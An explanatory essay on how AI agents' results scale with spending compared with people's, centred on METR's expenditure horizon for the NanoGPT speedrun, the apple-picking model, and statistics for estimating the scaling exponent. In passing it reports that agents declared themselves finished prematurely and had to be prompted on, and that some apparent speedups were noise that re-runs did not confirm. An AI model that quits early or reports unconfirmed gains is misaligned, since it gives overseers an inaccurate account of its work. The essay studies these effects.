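METR's software tasks, AISI's cyber tasks and Project Euler all grade difficulty by how long people take, so the human line has a slope of about one by construction. Open-ended optimisation allows a fairer test. The task is to make a program faster or raise a score, with no fixed end point, and researchers can plot what people and agents achieve against the resources each uses. Both curves are therefore measured, and either can bend. Continuous scores also carry more information than a pass or fail, so fewer runs are needed to tell two models apart, as METR points out.

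RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues published in 2024, was an early comparison of this kind. Agents and human experts worked on the same machine-learning engineering problems under a range of time limits. Agents did better than experts under short limits but worse under long ones. METR reports the same crossover in PaperBench, a 2025 test in which agents reproduce research papers. RE-Bench plotted scores against money as well as time, but it left out the cost of computing for experiments and didn't use the crossover point to rate the agents.

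In July 2026, METR used the crossing point as a measure of agents. An agent's expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which it improves the score at least as much as people would with the same money. If the curves cross once, at $3,000, the agent would improve the score more than people would on a $1,000 budget, but less on a $10,000 budget. METR tested this measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants train a small language model with 124 million parameters on eight H100 graphics processors.

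### What people spent on each 1%

METR's estimate that each 1% speedup takes about 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, rests on two weak sources. One is interviews with two contributors who had together produced 25 of the contest's 82 records. They remembered spending a total of 142 hours on six of those records, mostly on ideas that failed. The six records gained 9.8% in total, so each 1% took about 14 hours.

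The other source is Claude Opus 4.6, which read the code changes and discussion behind each record and estimated how long a single engineer would have needed. Its estimates averaged about 10 hours per 1% speedup. On the six records from the interviews, its total was 37% below what the contributors remembered, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58 to get about 16 hours. The 95% interval for this correction runs from 1.07 to 2.62, so even if everything else is right, a 1% speedup could cost anywhere from about $1,600 to $3,900.

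The exponent depends less on how many hours people need per record than on whether that number stays constant. METR expected it to rise as good ideas ran out, and was surprised that it didn't while the program's speed roughly doubled. The leaderboard is solid evidence that the average speedup per record held steady, but the estimates of hours per record are harder to trust. METR argues that the judge wasn't repeating a default answer, because its estimates varied widely (13 hours, give or take eight) without following the size or order of the records. But random guesses around 13 hours would produce the same pattern, and the judge estimated seven hours for one record where the contributor remembered 40. The claim of constant human returns therefore depends heavily on what two people recall, and METR doubts that returns would stay constant over a wider range.

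METR's estimate leaves out some human effort. One contributor mentioned about 500 hours of thinking and chatting about ideas over a year, which METR did not assign to any record. Spread over that contributor's 18 records, this comes to about 28 hours each, more than the 24 hours that the six records took on average. The estimate also leaves out people's computing costs, but the two contributors spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each, less than a tenth of the cost of their labour.

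### What agents did with $10,000

METR gave six models up to five days and $10,000 each, including processor costs. The models started from record 78, set in March 2026 with a training time of 85.56 seconds, and had no information about later records. METR had first tried starting from a five-minute record from November 2024, but the models had memorised what people did next. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one.

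Each agent had 32 processors and could run many experiments at once. If an agent declared itself finished early, the software prompted it to continue. Training times and final accuracy vary a little from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of changes and keeps the best result will seem to make progress even if none of the changes helps. METR therefore re-ran each apparent improvement at least 40 times. The re-runs confirmed none of the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300.

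Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speedup, about 1.5%, or 1.3 seconds. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. These gains are comparable to one or two typical human records. Much of Opus 4.8's gain came from giving a larger share of the training steps to the last stage, in which the small model sees longer stretches of text. GPT-5.5 rewrote the data loading after its training logs showed that this step took time. The contest's maintainer called this the "coolest one" of the changes.

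The maintainer would have rejected other changes as too brittle, such as freezing part of the network once the model was very close to the target. The acceptable changes made up roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. At $2,500 per 1%, they would be worth about $2,250 and $1,250 of human labour respectively. GPT-5.5 produced around 650 variants of the program, mostly different combinations of a few settings.

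The contest's official history already credits four records to AI agents working with human co-authors. In one, the agent discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. But METR (2026) notes that the teams did not disclose their inference spending, and nobody knows how many failed attempts came before these records, so the records can't be plotted on a cost curve.

### Where the curves cross

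The expenditure horizon is very sensitive to the assumed cost of human work, so METR recalculated it for the two best models using a lower and a higher cost. The human and agent curves meet at the horizon, so dividing the horizon by the assumed human cost of a 1% speedup gives the agent's percentage speedup at that budget.

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Horizon, Opus 4.8 | Speedup at that budget | Horizon, GPT-5.5 | Speedup at that budget |
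|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

If a 1% improvement costs people $1,000, using either agent is hardly ever worth the money. If it costs them $10,000, the agents are competitive for projects that would take a person one or two weeks. The 500 uncounted hours might justify doubling the human cost to $5,000, which would put Opus 4.8's horizon at around $7,000.

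The speedups in the table allow a rough estimate of the exponent, which METR doesn't calculate. Between $160 and $2,300, GPT-5.5's spending grew 14-fold and its speedup nearly sixfold, which gives an exponent of 0.66. Between $2,300 and $9,400, spending quadrupled and the speedup grew by about 2%, which gives an exponent of 0.02. The corresponding figures for Opus 4.8 are 0.72 and 0.06, although its last point lies beyond the planned limit of $10,000 and may be based on the assumption that the curve stayed flat.

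These exponents are closely related to α, but they use human-equivalent labour in place of task length. If people need the same amount of labour for each 1% speedup, their exponent on this scale is one, which here is an empirical finding. The agents' exponents don't depend on what that amount is. A larger amount moves the crossing point, but it multiplies the labour value of every speedup by the same factor, so the slope stays the same.

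Experiments, rather than tokens, made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks the agents ran them inefficiently because processors were always available. The human contributors mostly worked on a single processor, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". A more economical set-up would make the agents much cheaper without raising their horizons much. If all of Opus 4.8's costs fell to a fifth, it would reach its plateau after less spending, but the plateau would still be a speed gain of only about 1.5%, which people can achieve for $3,750. Its horizon would rise from $3,300 to only nearly $3,750.

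Once a curve is this flat, the horizon mainly reflects how much human labour it takes to match the plateau. METR's survey of metrics also notes that the measure becomes unstable when the two curves have similar slopes. It has no finite value if the agent stays ahead at every budget, a case that matters for forecasts.

### Low apples and high apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for why an agent might start fast and then stall. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can reach all of them, given time. A robot is cheaper to run but can only reach those below a certain height. If a share λ of the apples is within the robot's reach, then

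apples remaining = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

where x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on the person and the agent, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds unpicked apples. Both of them work on the low apples, but only the person works on the high ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent can reach 40% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast per dollar as a person does. The person picks about 10% of the remaining apples with each $1,000.

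| Money spent | Picked by a person alone | Picked by an agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 10% | 25% |
| $2,000 | 18% | 35% |
| $5,000 | 39% | 40% |
| $10,000 | 63% | 40% |
| $20,000 | 86% | 40% |

The expenditure horizon here is about $5,100. A second $5,000 agent run finds almost no more apples, while a second $5,000 of human work finds another 24% of the apples.

A sensible buyer would switch entirely from the agent to people once another dollar spent on the agent buys no more than a dollar spent on a person. In this example, that happens after about $1,800, well before the crossing point. By then, the agent has picked a third of the apples, which would have cost about $4,100 with a person, so the buyer has saved about $2,300.

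In the model, the agent's exponent starts near one, because at first it picks apples in proportion to what it spends, and falls towards zero as the low branches empty. The person picks a constant fraction of the remaining apples with each dollar. That resembles the pattern METR later found in NanoGPT, where each 1% improvement kept costing people about the same. The drop in the agents' exponents from about 0.7 to almost zero also fits the model. Cunningham and Shetty see roughly the same shapes in RE-Bench.

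The model also implies that an agent gains less if other agents have already improved the code. Record 78 already included AI contributions, which should have shortened the horizons METR measured. Agents should do better on code that people have optimised less, and the researcher Andrej Karpathy's experience with his own small training program is consistent with this. In about two days, an agent tried some 700 changes and kept around 20, which together cut the time to reach a set level of ability by about 11%.

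Cunningham and Shetty assume the stall, though, by stipulating that no amount of money lifts the agent above its height. A real agent might occasionally find a harder idea by chance, and its curve would then keep rising slowly. METR describes the newer models' curves as roughly log-linear into the thousands of dollars, which fits a slow rise better than a hard ceiling. Cunningham and Shetty's model also leaves out how one discovery opens up others, and any improvement by the person or the agent in knowing where to look.

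Cunningham and Shetty guessed in one passage that agents in March 2026 could do the equivalent of about a week of professional work on such problems, and in another that they could do about a month. The best horizon in METR's study was $3,300, or 22 hours at $150 an hour.

### Is the agent doing more than guessing again?

In *Humans Still Beat Agents in the Long Horizon*, Mang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a measure for agents that doesn't require an estimate of human wages. The measure is how fast a contestant's best result would improve over repeated attempts if they learned nothing from one attempt to the next.

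Suppose one contestant makes 10 independent attempts and another, equally able, makes one. The best of the 11 results is equally likely to be any of them, so the first contestant wins 10 times out of 11. In general, k_a attempts beat k_b attempts with probability

k_a / (k_a + k_b).

This is the formula behind Elo ratings, which put chess players' wins and losses on a single scale. Here the rating is the logarithm of the number of attempts. With repeated sampling, the rating therefore rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, gaining 400 points on the usual chess scale for every tenfold increase in attempts. A contestant whose rating rises faster than this is learning from earlier attempts, and one whose rating rises more slowly would do better to start over.

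Ratings also avoid the problem of units, because they depend only on which result wins, not by how much. In one well-known circle-packing puzzle, raising the score from 1 to 2 can be trivial, while raising it from 2.35 to 2.36 is a real achievement.

Mang and colleagues applied this to a two-week programming contest from 2022, before coding agents were widely used. Contestants wrote programs that add dots to a grid by completing rectangles, with dots further from the centre scoring more. The researchers gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, with five 24-hour runs of up to 100 million tokens each. The agents could submit programs, see their scores and revise. If an agent stopped early, the researchers resumed the same session.

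Both agents improved quickly in the first few hours and had flattened by the end of the day, when their ratings were rising more slowly than repeated sampling would predict. The leading human contestants started more slowly, kept improving for days and finished far ahead. Over the longer stretch, their ratings rose faster than repeated sampling would predict. That is a demanding standard, because even if 14 days had been worth only 14 separate one-day attempts, the best of them would have beaten another one-day result 14 times in 15.

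Some of this steepness probably comes from how Mang and colleagues drew the human curve. They picked the top 10 and top 50 contestants by final standing, which favours people who improved late. The curve also measures time since the contest opened, not time spent working. Someone who started on the third day would have no score for two days and then rise abruptly. Neither point explains why the agents fell below their own reference line, but that result comes from one problem and a single day.

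### One day of work or four quarters of a day

*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) directly compared long runs with repeated sampling, using much newer models. Its benchmark has 25 tasks in speeding up or slimming down the software that trains and runs AI models. The smallest tasks involve a single mathematical operation and have a 12-hour limit, while larger ones involve a component or a whole system and have a 24-hour limit. For six tasks, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 either one full-length run or several shorter runs totalling the same number of processor hours, and kept the best result.

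| Type of task | Best of four short runs, as a share of one long run's score |
|---|---|
| Single operation | 102.6% |
| Component | 96.9% |
| Whole system | 77.3% |

One long run won nine of the 12 comparisons, including all four on whole systems. On those tasks, the agents evidently used what they had learned or built earlier in the run, an ability Mang and colleagues found lacking in older models. Fixing one bottleneck in a system can expose another, so the work is serial. On single operations, four fresh starts were about as good. GPT-6 Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, but Opus 5.5 did better with short runs on three. The averages are rough because there were only two tasks of each type.

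In the main experiment, six models each made one run on every task. Of these 150 runs, 135 improved their best score in the second half of their time. The median gain was about 3%, though 33 runs gained more than 10%. About a third of the runs (51) set a new best after going at least a quarter of their time without progress, so stopping them when they stalled would have missed the improvement.

Some apparent plateaus occurred only because the agent stopped early. In three runs that Hu and colleagues examined, the agent declared that it had finished, a program prompted it to continue, and its score then rose by 7%, 14% and 25%.

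But *Infrathon* doesn't measure how human performance grows with time. Its tasks come with existing human solutions, and on one task, compressing a video model's memory, Opus 5.5 raised the compression from about 7-fold to 20-fold with better picture quality. Nobody recorded how long the human solution took or how much another week would have improved it, so we can't tell whether a 3% gain from doubling the time is better or worse than a person would manage.

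### Changing the scaffold

The plateau may also be partly due to the scaffold. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, tested a scaffold for long research runs with GPT-5.5, one of the models that levelled off in METR's study. On four software tasks, the scaffold was behind the best rival for each task after 175 million tokens and ahead after 700 million. The slope of a model's curve can therefore depend on the software around it, and a test that stopped at 175 million tokens would have favoured the scaffolds that were behind at 700 million.

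The scaffold seems to matter less on the speedrun itself. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a test of three models, each with two scaffolds, on a version of the contest. The choice of scaffold had little effect on the final records compared with the noise between runs. Noise is a serious obstacle in these experiments because few groups have the resources to repeat a run that lasts several days.

### Newer models without a human curve

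The models METR tested include GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* lists Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as missing, and the study also predates GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5. Some of these models have been run on similar problems, but without an estimate of what people would have spent to make the same progress.

The largest of these experiments is *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026), in which the AI company Prime Intellect ran 18 models a total of 153 times. It used a different track of the speedrun, in which contestants try to reach the target in the fewest training steps and may change little beyond the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights. The agents had no internet access. They started from 3,290 steps, and the best human claim was 2,600.

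Fable 5 got down to 3,010 steps in the first day and 2,726 after almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap. Opus 5 closed 54% in about three days. Opus 4.8, the best performer in METR's study, closed 39% in the same time, and GPT-5.5 closed 8% in about a day. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. According to Prime Intellect, nearly all the models had similar ideas, but the stronger ones were better at running experiments. They repeated tests that had borderline results, went back to ideas that had failed under an earlier version of the program, and removed changes that no longer helped.

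Fable 5's share of the gap doubled, from 41% to 82%, while its running time grew almost ninefold. On the raw scale of steps, that is an exponent of about 0.3, but people's returns on this track may also diminish. The result also favours the model, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising after the first day, when two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps.

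In an earlier round, described in Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents used about 14,000 processor hours over two weeks in May. The better one, with Opus 4.7, reached 2,930 steps when the human baseline was 2,990, an improvement of 2%. At an illustrative $2 per processor hour, the experiments would have cost $28,000. Nobody has asked this track's contributors how long their records took, so it is unknown whether people would have needed more or less than $28,000 to save the same 60 steps.

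## Why the estimates disagree, and how far sparse data can settle the exponent

The table compares the estimates using the horizon exponent α, which is about one for people. For studies that measured b instead, it shows 1/b, which equals α only if a large enough budget would solve every task.

| Measurement | α, or 1/b | What varied | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's figures for GPT-5 on METR's software tasks | 0.31 | Spending limit, applied after the runs | Model, 50% success |
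| Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, same kind of task | Probably well below 0.3 | Token limit, 8 to 32 million, with new runs | Model, scaffold, 50% success |
| AISI's cyber tasks, one recent model | 0.60 | Token limit, 2.5 to 50 million | Model, 80% success |
| Lyptus Research's cyber tasks, GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.76 | Token limit, 2 to 10 million, failures re-run | Model, 50% success |
| METR's NanoGPT study, GPT-5.5 | 0.66, then 0.02 | Money spent | Model, starting program |
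| Solved runs on METR's software tasks | About 1 or higher (1/b) | Task length | Model, solved runs only |
| AISI's fewest tokens per task | Probably 1.0 to 1.4 (1/b) | Task length | One success by any model |
| Holmes and Schmitt's Project Euler fit, GPT-5.4 | 1.55 (1/b) | Task length | Model, at least 50% success |

Researchers found α below one when they raised the budget and measured the change in horizon, but 1/b of about one or higher when they compared solved tasks of different lengths. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from measuring in two different ways, and it could persist even if one team made both measurements on the same model. The rest comes from small samples and analysis choices, some of which have effects large enough to reverse the comparison with people.

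### Slopes through two points

AISI's 0.60 comes from two horizons, at budgets 20-fold apart. Suppose each horizon is uncertain by a factor of 1.5 (one standard error). On a logarithmic scale that is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the slope is

SE(α) = √2 × ln 1.5 / ln 20 ≈ 0.19.

The 95% interval around 0.60 then runs from about 0.22 to 0.97. The same calculation gives a standard error of 0.18 for GPT-5's α of 0.31. The gap between the two estimates is only 1.1 times its standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

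A standard error of a factor of 1.5 is realistic for a horizon estimate. In a review of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) reports that the confidence interval for a horizon often extends a factor of two in both directions. If that is a 95% interval, one standard error is a factor of about 1.4. For Claude Opus 4.5, whose interval runs from under two hours to over 20 hours, the standard error is a factor of about 1.85.

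But the two errors are probably correlated. These intervals mostly reflect which tasks are in the collection, and a model faces the same tasks at both budgets. If the tasks are unusually easy for it, both horizons come out too long and the ratio between them changes less. METR similarly notes that error bars on comparisons between models are a bit smaller because the models' results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.8 between the two errors, the standard error of α would drop from 0.19 to 0.09. Nobody has published this correlation for horizons at different budgets. It is probably lower when the budgets are far apart, since short tasks then largely determine one horizon and long tasks the other.

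Testing more budgets within the same range improves precision only slightly. Five evenly spaced budgets with independent errors would lower the standard error from 0.19 to 0.17, though they would also show whether the curve bends. Widening the range to 1,000-fold would lower it to 0.08, even with two budgets.

The choice of curve adds an error that repeated runs don't remove. METR's logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole fitted curve and lengthen the 50% horizon. When METR counted Claude Opus 4.6 as passing every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A larger budget that only fixed careless mistakes could therefore produce a negative α.

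Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If a different curve changed only the high-budget horizon, then over a 20-fold range of budgets α could fall by up to 0.14 at 50% success or rise by up to 0.23 at 80%. AISI used the 80% horizon and METR the 50% one, so the choice of curve alone could account for much of the gap between their estimates.

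### Predicting tokens from time, or time from tokens

Holmes and Schmitt found an exponent b of 0.644 for GPT-5.4 by predicting tokens from human time, with an R² of 0.541. Predicting human time from tokens instead gives a slope of R² / b = 0.541 / 0.644 = 0.84, which corresponds to an exponent of 1 / 0.84 = 1.19 for tokens against time.

So from the same points, we get that a problem that takes people ten times as long needs either 4.4 or about 15 times the tokens, depending on the direction of the regression, and the model scales either better or worse than people. Of the 20 exponents below one that Holmes and Schmitt report, 18 rise above one when the regression is reversed. The other two are Gemini 3.1 Pro's, which ends up almost exactly at one, and GPT-5.1's, which ends up at 0.90.

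The right direction for the regression depends on where the scatter comes from. An ordinary regression treats the predictor as exact and attributes all the scatter to the other variable. The correct exponent would be 0.644 if the human times were exact and token use varied by luck, or 1.19 if token use were exact and the human times were noisy. Deming regression, which allows for errors in both variables, gives 0.84 if the error variances are equal.

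GPT-5.4's b could be one only if errors in human time made up about 36% of the variance in log times. That share seems too high if the errors resemble METR's. METR estimates that the error in a single timed attempt has a standard deviation of 0.78 in natural logarithms, so most attempts are within a factor of three of the true length. Holmes and Schmitt average five solvers, which would leave about 7% of the variance as error if problem lengths have a standard deviation of 1.3 on the same scale. The 1.3 is a rough guess based on how few problems take longer than three or four hours. Correcting for this much error would raise b only to about 0.69.

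The remaining scatter is then mostly real, because some problems are hard for people and easy for models, or the reverse. Which variable to regress on the other depends on the question. A buyer who knows how long a job would take an engineer and wants to predict how many tokens a model will use should use 0.644. Gowers's conjecture is about how two search times grow with the length of a proof, which neither variable measures directly, so neither regression tests it cleanly.

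Timing errors are a bigger problem for AISI's power law, because most of its tasks come from METR. METR's error is 0.78 for a task one person completed and 1.05 for a task whose length somebody estimated. If true task lengths have a standard deviation of 1.5, a true exponent b of one would be measured as 0.79 with single timings and 0.67 with estimates. Most of AISI's range of 0.7 to 1.0 could therefore come from a true exponent of one.

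Success rates have the same problem. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, an essay about how few tasks support METR's trend, fitted lines between task length and average success in both directions. The line that predicted human time from success was much steeper than the usual one, which predicts success from human time.

### Tasks that no budget would solve

A fit on solved tasks measures how much the solvable ones cost. The horizon also depends on how many tasks are solvable at all. Let q be the share of tasks of a given length that a model could solve with some budget, and F the share of those that it can solve within budget C. The 50% horizon is the length at which

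q × F = 1/2.

When q is 1, the budget has to cover half of the solvable tasks. When q is 0.6, it has to cover 83% of them, including some of the ones that need a large budget. When q falls to 0.5, no budget is enough.

To get the exponent, suppose that q falls as task length to the power −k, that the typical solvable task needs a × t^b tokens, and that these needs follow a logistic distribution with spread s on a logarithmic scale. As the budget grows, the fall in q and the rise in F have to cancel, so

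k × d(ln H) = (1 − F) / s × [d(ln C) − b × d(ln H)].

Solving for the slope gives

α = 1 / (b + k × s / (1 − F)).

If k is zero, α is 1/b. Any decline in the solvable share lowers α, and the effect grows without limit as F approaches one.

The table uses invented numbers. Every one-hour task is solvable, the solvable share halves with each tenfold increase in task length, and b is one. The typical one-hour task needs a million tokens, and half of the solvable tasks of a given length need a number of tokens within a factor of three of what is typical for that length.

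| 50% horizon | Share solvable at that length | Budget needed | α at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100% | 1 million | 0.62 |
| 2 hours | 81% | 3.2 million | 0.56 |
| 5 hours | 62% | 22 million | 0.38 |
| 9 hours | 52% | 280 million | 0.09 |

In this example, the average α between one million and 22 million tokens is 0.52, although b is one throughout, so AISI's α of 0.60 and its b of 0.7 to 1.0 could both be right. The horizon can never exceed ten hours, and the 80% horizon would stop at about two hours, because less than 80% of longer tasks are solvable. The 80% horizon therefore isn't a safer way to measure α, even though it usually falls among shorter and better-tested tasks.

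Studies also differ in whether they count failed attempts. Holmes and Schmitt include the tokens from failures, while the main analysis of METR's solved runs leaves them out. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which compares how efficiently 27 models use tools, reports that failed runs typically took about twice as many rounds of generation as successful ones. If a failure uses twice as many tokens as a success, and the success rate falls from 95% on six-minute tasks to 50% on four-hour tasks, counting failures raises b by 0.27. METR's b is about one or lower, and counting failures the same way could raise it above one. The software tasks would then look less like Project Euler, where b is 0.644 with failures already included.

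### Runs that reach the limit

When a run reaches its token limit without solving the task, the analyst knows only that it needed more tokens, if any number would have been enough. Statisticians call such runs censored, and most of them come from long tasks. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, its simulated network attack, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and in its tests no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a 10-million-token limit, a fit to solved tasks would have excluded this task entirely.

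Leaving out censored runs biases the estimate of b downward. Suppose the typical one-hour task needs 1 million tokens and the typical ten-hour task needs 10 million, so the true b is one. Suppose also that individual tasks vary around these values with a standard deviation of one in natural logarithms. With a limit of 10 million tokens, the model solves almost all of the one-hour tasks but only the half of the ten-hour tasks that need the fewest tokens. The median for that half is 5.1 million tokens, so the fitted b would be about 0.71.

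A median over all the runs avoids this as long as the model solves more than half of the tasks at each length. A full likelihood uses more of the data. A run that succeeds after c tokens contributes q × f(c), where q is the chance that the model can solve a task of that length and f is the distribution of tokens needed for the solvable tasks. A censored run, which reaches the token limit C without succeeding, contributes 1 − q × F(C), where F is the cumulative distribution of f. This is the chance that the task needs more than C tokens or is unsolvable. Medical statisticians use the same approach, called a cure model, for trials in which some patients never relapse.

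Such a model can't always separate the two reasons for failure. If an AI solves 30% of ten-hour tasks within 10 million tokens, the other 70% may be beyond its ability or may just need more tokens. When successes are still arriving at nine million tokens, a larger budget would probably add more, but if the last one came at two million, the curve has probably reached its plateau. If the budget is too small to show either pattern, the estimate depends on the shape the analyst assumed for F.

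Many unsuccessful runs end before reaching their token limit and need separate treatment. On SWE-Bench Pro, with feedback on each answer, McFadyen and colleagues stopped 31% of runs because the model kept repeating itself, while only 0.3% ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench, the shares were 21% and 13%. A run that ended before its limit, at one million tokens, would not have used a larger budget, at least in that scaffold, so treating it as censored at that point would be too optimistic. Project Euler has a related problem, because many of the models had a hard cap on output and runs that hit it counted as failures.

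### Too few long tasks

*How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original collection had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models' horizons lay for most of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks but none of the six two-to-four-hour ones. According to the essay, this is probably because most of those six were cybersecurity puzzles, and AI companies were cautious about cyber skills at the time. If a model is weak at the subject that most tasks of a certain length test, its horizon will stall at that length however many tokens it gets.

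Horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen than for software and research tasks. A constant factor like that would not change α within one domain. But if the longer tasks in a mixed collection more often required looking at a screen, α would appear lower than it is.

METR's later collection has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and a few of them can change a model's estimated horizon substantially. Removing the 34 public tasks lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because they include a handful of machine-learning problems from RE-Bench on which the model scored highly. If those problems affected only the high-budget horizon, they would raise α by 0.17 over a 20-fold range of budgets.

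The recorded lengths of the longest tasks are probably also overstated, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. METR's rough correction lowers the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%. If only the high-budget horizon were too long, a 30% correction would lower α by 0.12, and a 60% correction would lower it by 0.31.

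A ceiling on task length has the opposite effect, lowering the measured α. Suppose a model's true horizon rises from four hours to 40 when its budget grows tenfold, so that α is one. If the tasks are too short to measure a horizon above 16 hours, the measured α would be 0.60. By February 2026, METR (2026) already described its enlarged task collection as nearly saturated, so this error now affects the best models most.

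### What counts as the budget

In most of these studies, C is a token limit, and few runs use all of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the limit rises 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Under either limit, 60% of runs finish after half a million tokens. The other 40% use all 2.5 million tokens under the lower limit and an average of 15 million under the higher one. Average use therefore rises only from 1.3 to 6.3 million tokens, or 4.8-fold. If the horizon grows sixfold, α is 0.60 when C means the limit and 1.14 when it means average use.

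METR's survey of capability metrics similarly distinguishes a fixed limit for every task from an average budget that goes mostly to the harder tasks. People usually work in the second way. For example, an engineer with a week for ten jobs will usually spend more time on the harder ones.

To measure how a token budget affects performance, experimenters have to set the budget rather than compare runs by how many tokens they happened to use. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that higher token use did not come with higher success rates. But hard tasks make runs both longer and less successful, so this pattern could appear even if a larger budget would help on every task.

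The exponent b also depends on which tokens are counted. In the same study, coding agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single round of reasoning, mainly because they keep rereading earlier text. In *Beyond Task Success*, total tokens grew more than proportionally with the number of rounds for all 27 models. If the number of rounds grows in proportion to human time, and total tokens grow as the number of rounds to the power of 1.3 (an invented value), then b is 1.3 when measured in total tokens. If each round also adds the same amount of new text, b is 1.0 when measured in output tokens.

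Changing the scaffold can change b even more than changing the unit does. GPT-5's b on Project Euler went from 0.40 to 0.93 with a different scaffold. McFadyen and colleagues used a single simple scaffold for their main experiment and warn that some of the differences between benchmarks may come from that scaffold.

Most of the budget curves also come from runs in which the agent was planning for a larger limit than the one the analyst later applied. This mismatch could account for over a third of AISI's estimate of 0.60. METR's survey recommends telling both people and agents their budget and how their work will be scored. The Claude Code test, in which the agent could see its remaining tokens, gave one of the lowest values in the table, although it covered only a fourfold range.

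### Smooth totals from steep curves

Success rates over a whole benchmark often rise in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the token budget. Jorgensen and colleagues found that on individual tasks in two agent evaluations, the chance of success instead stays low until the budget nears a certain size and then climbs steeply. A straight line for these evaluations as a whole therefore wouldn't mean that each tenfold increase in budget makes the model a little better at every task.

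They approximate each task's curve with an S-shaped function, which they justify by treating an agent's progress as a random walk. The agent's steps mostly take it towards the solution, with some setbacks. Over a long run, good and bad luck partly cancel, so most successful runs on the same task need roughly similar numbers of tokens.

Independent retries behave differently from a single serial run. If each short attempt has the same small chance of success, raising the chance of at least one success from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many attempts. If the number of tokens a serial run needs has a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logarithms (an illustrative value), the same increase takes only 3.6 times as many tokens. Jorgensen and colleagues conclude from the narrow spread in token needs that serial and parallel scaling are distinct.

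Steep curves for individual tasks add up to a straight line when the tasks' thresholds are evenly spread on the logarithmic axis. For example, if 100 tasks have thresholds spread evenly on that axis from 10,000 to 100 million tokens, each tenfold increase in the budget passes 25 thresholds. The score therefore rises by 25 points, even though hardly any single task improves gradually.

The slope of such a line therefore depends on the benchmark as well as the model. If task lengths are spread evenly over D factors of ten and the token threshold for a task of length t grows as t^b, the score rises by 100 / (D × b) points for each tenfold increase in tokens. With tasks from one minute to about 17 hours, D is three, and the gain is 33 points if b is one and 22 if b is 1.5. With tasks from one hour to ten, D is one, and a b of 1.5 gives 67 points.

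In repeated sampling, averaging over problems can also turn steep individual curves into a smooth one. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied small language models on 128 mathematics problems and larger ones on 159 harmful requests that the models should refuse. On each problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over all problems improves much more slowly, as a power law, because a few problems have tiny chances of success. One model, Llama 3 8B, gave in to every harmful request within the sampling budget, so it lacked these very hard cases and its average rose faster than a power law.

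Schaeffer and colleagues' power law relates success rates to the number of attempts, so its exponent isn't α, but their way of estimating it suits sparse data. They fit the distribution of success chances across problems, then calculate the curve from it. They treat a problem with no success in 1,000 attempts as having some chance below one in 1,000, rather than zero. They report that this method forecasts as accurately as an ordinary fit while using 100 to 10,000 times less compute.

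### What 20 short runs can predict

The full evaluation by Jorgensen and colleagues takes five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run, so testing one model uses at most about 27 billion tokens. They found that Bayesian fits to 20 runs capped at one million tokens can distinguish successive generations of models. Even 20 such runs on every task would use at most 2.1 billion tokens. A Bayesian fit starts with a plausible range for each quantity and narrows it as results come in. It can also use censored runs, those cut off at the cap, as evidence that a task needs more than a million tokens.

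Telling two model generations apart is easier than measuring α. If the newer model solves the easier tasks sooner and more often, short runs are enough to detect the difference. But α depends on how performance changes as the budget grows, and most of the tasks that matter for measuring that change need more than the capped budget.

If a model fails all 20 runs on a task at one million tokens, its chance of success at that budget is below 14%, with 95% confidence. With the steep curve from the earlier example, the budget for a 50% chance must then be above 1.7 million tokens. It could be two million or 200 million, or no budget might be enough. An analyst can fill the gap by assuming that this task follows the same trend as easier ones, but the exponent is supposed to show whether it does. Jorgensen and colleagues found it hard to predict which previously unsolved tasks a new model will solve,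 and conclude that evaluators will have to keep increasing serial budgets.

### A study that would measure the exponent

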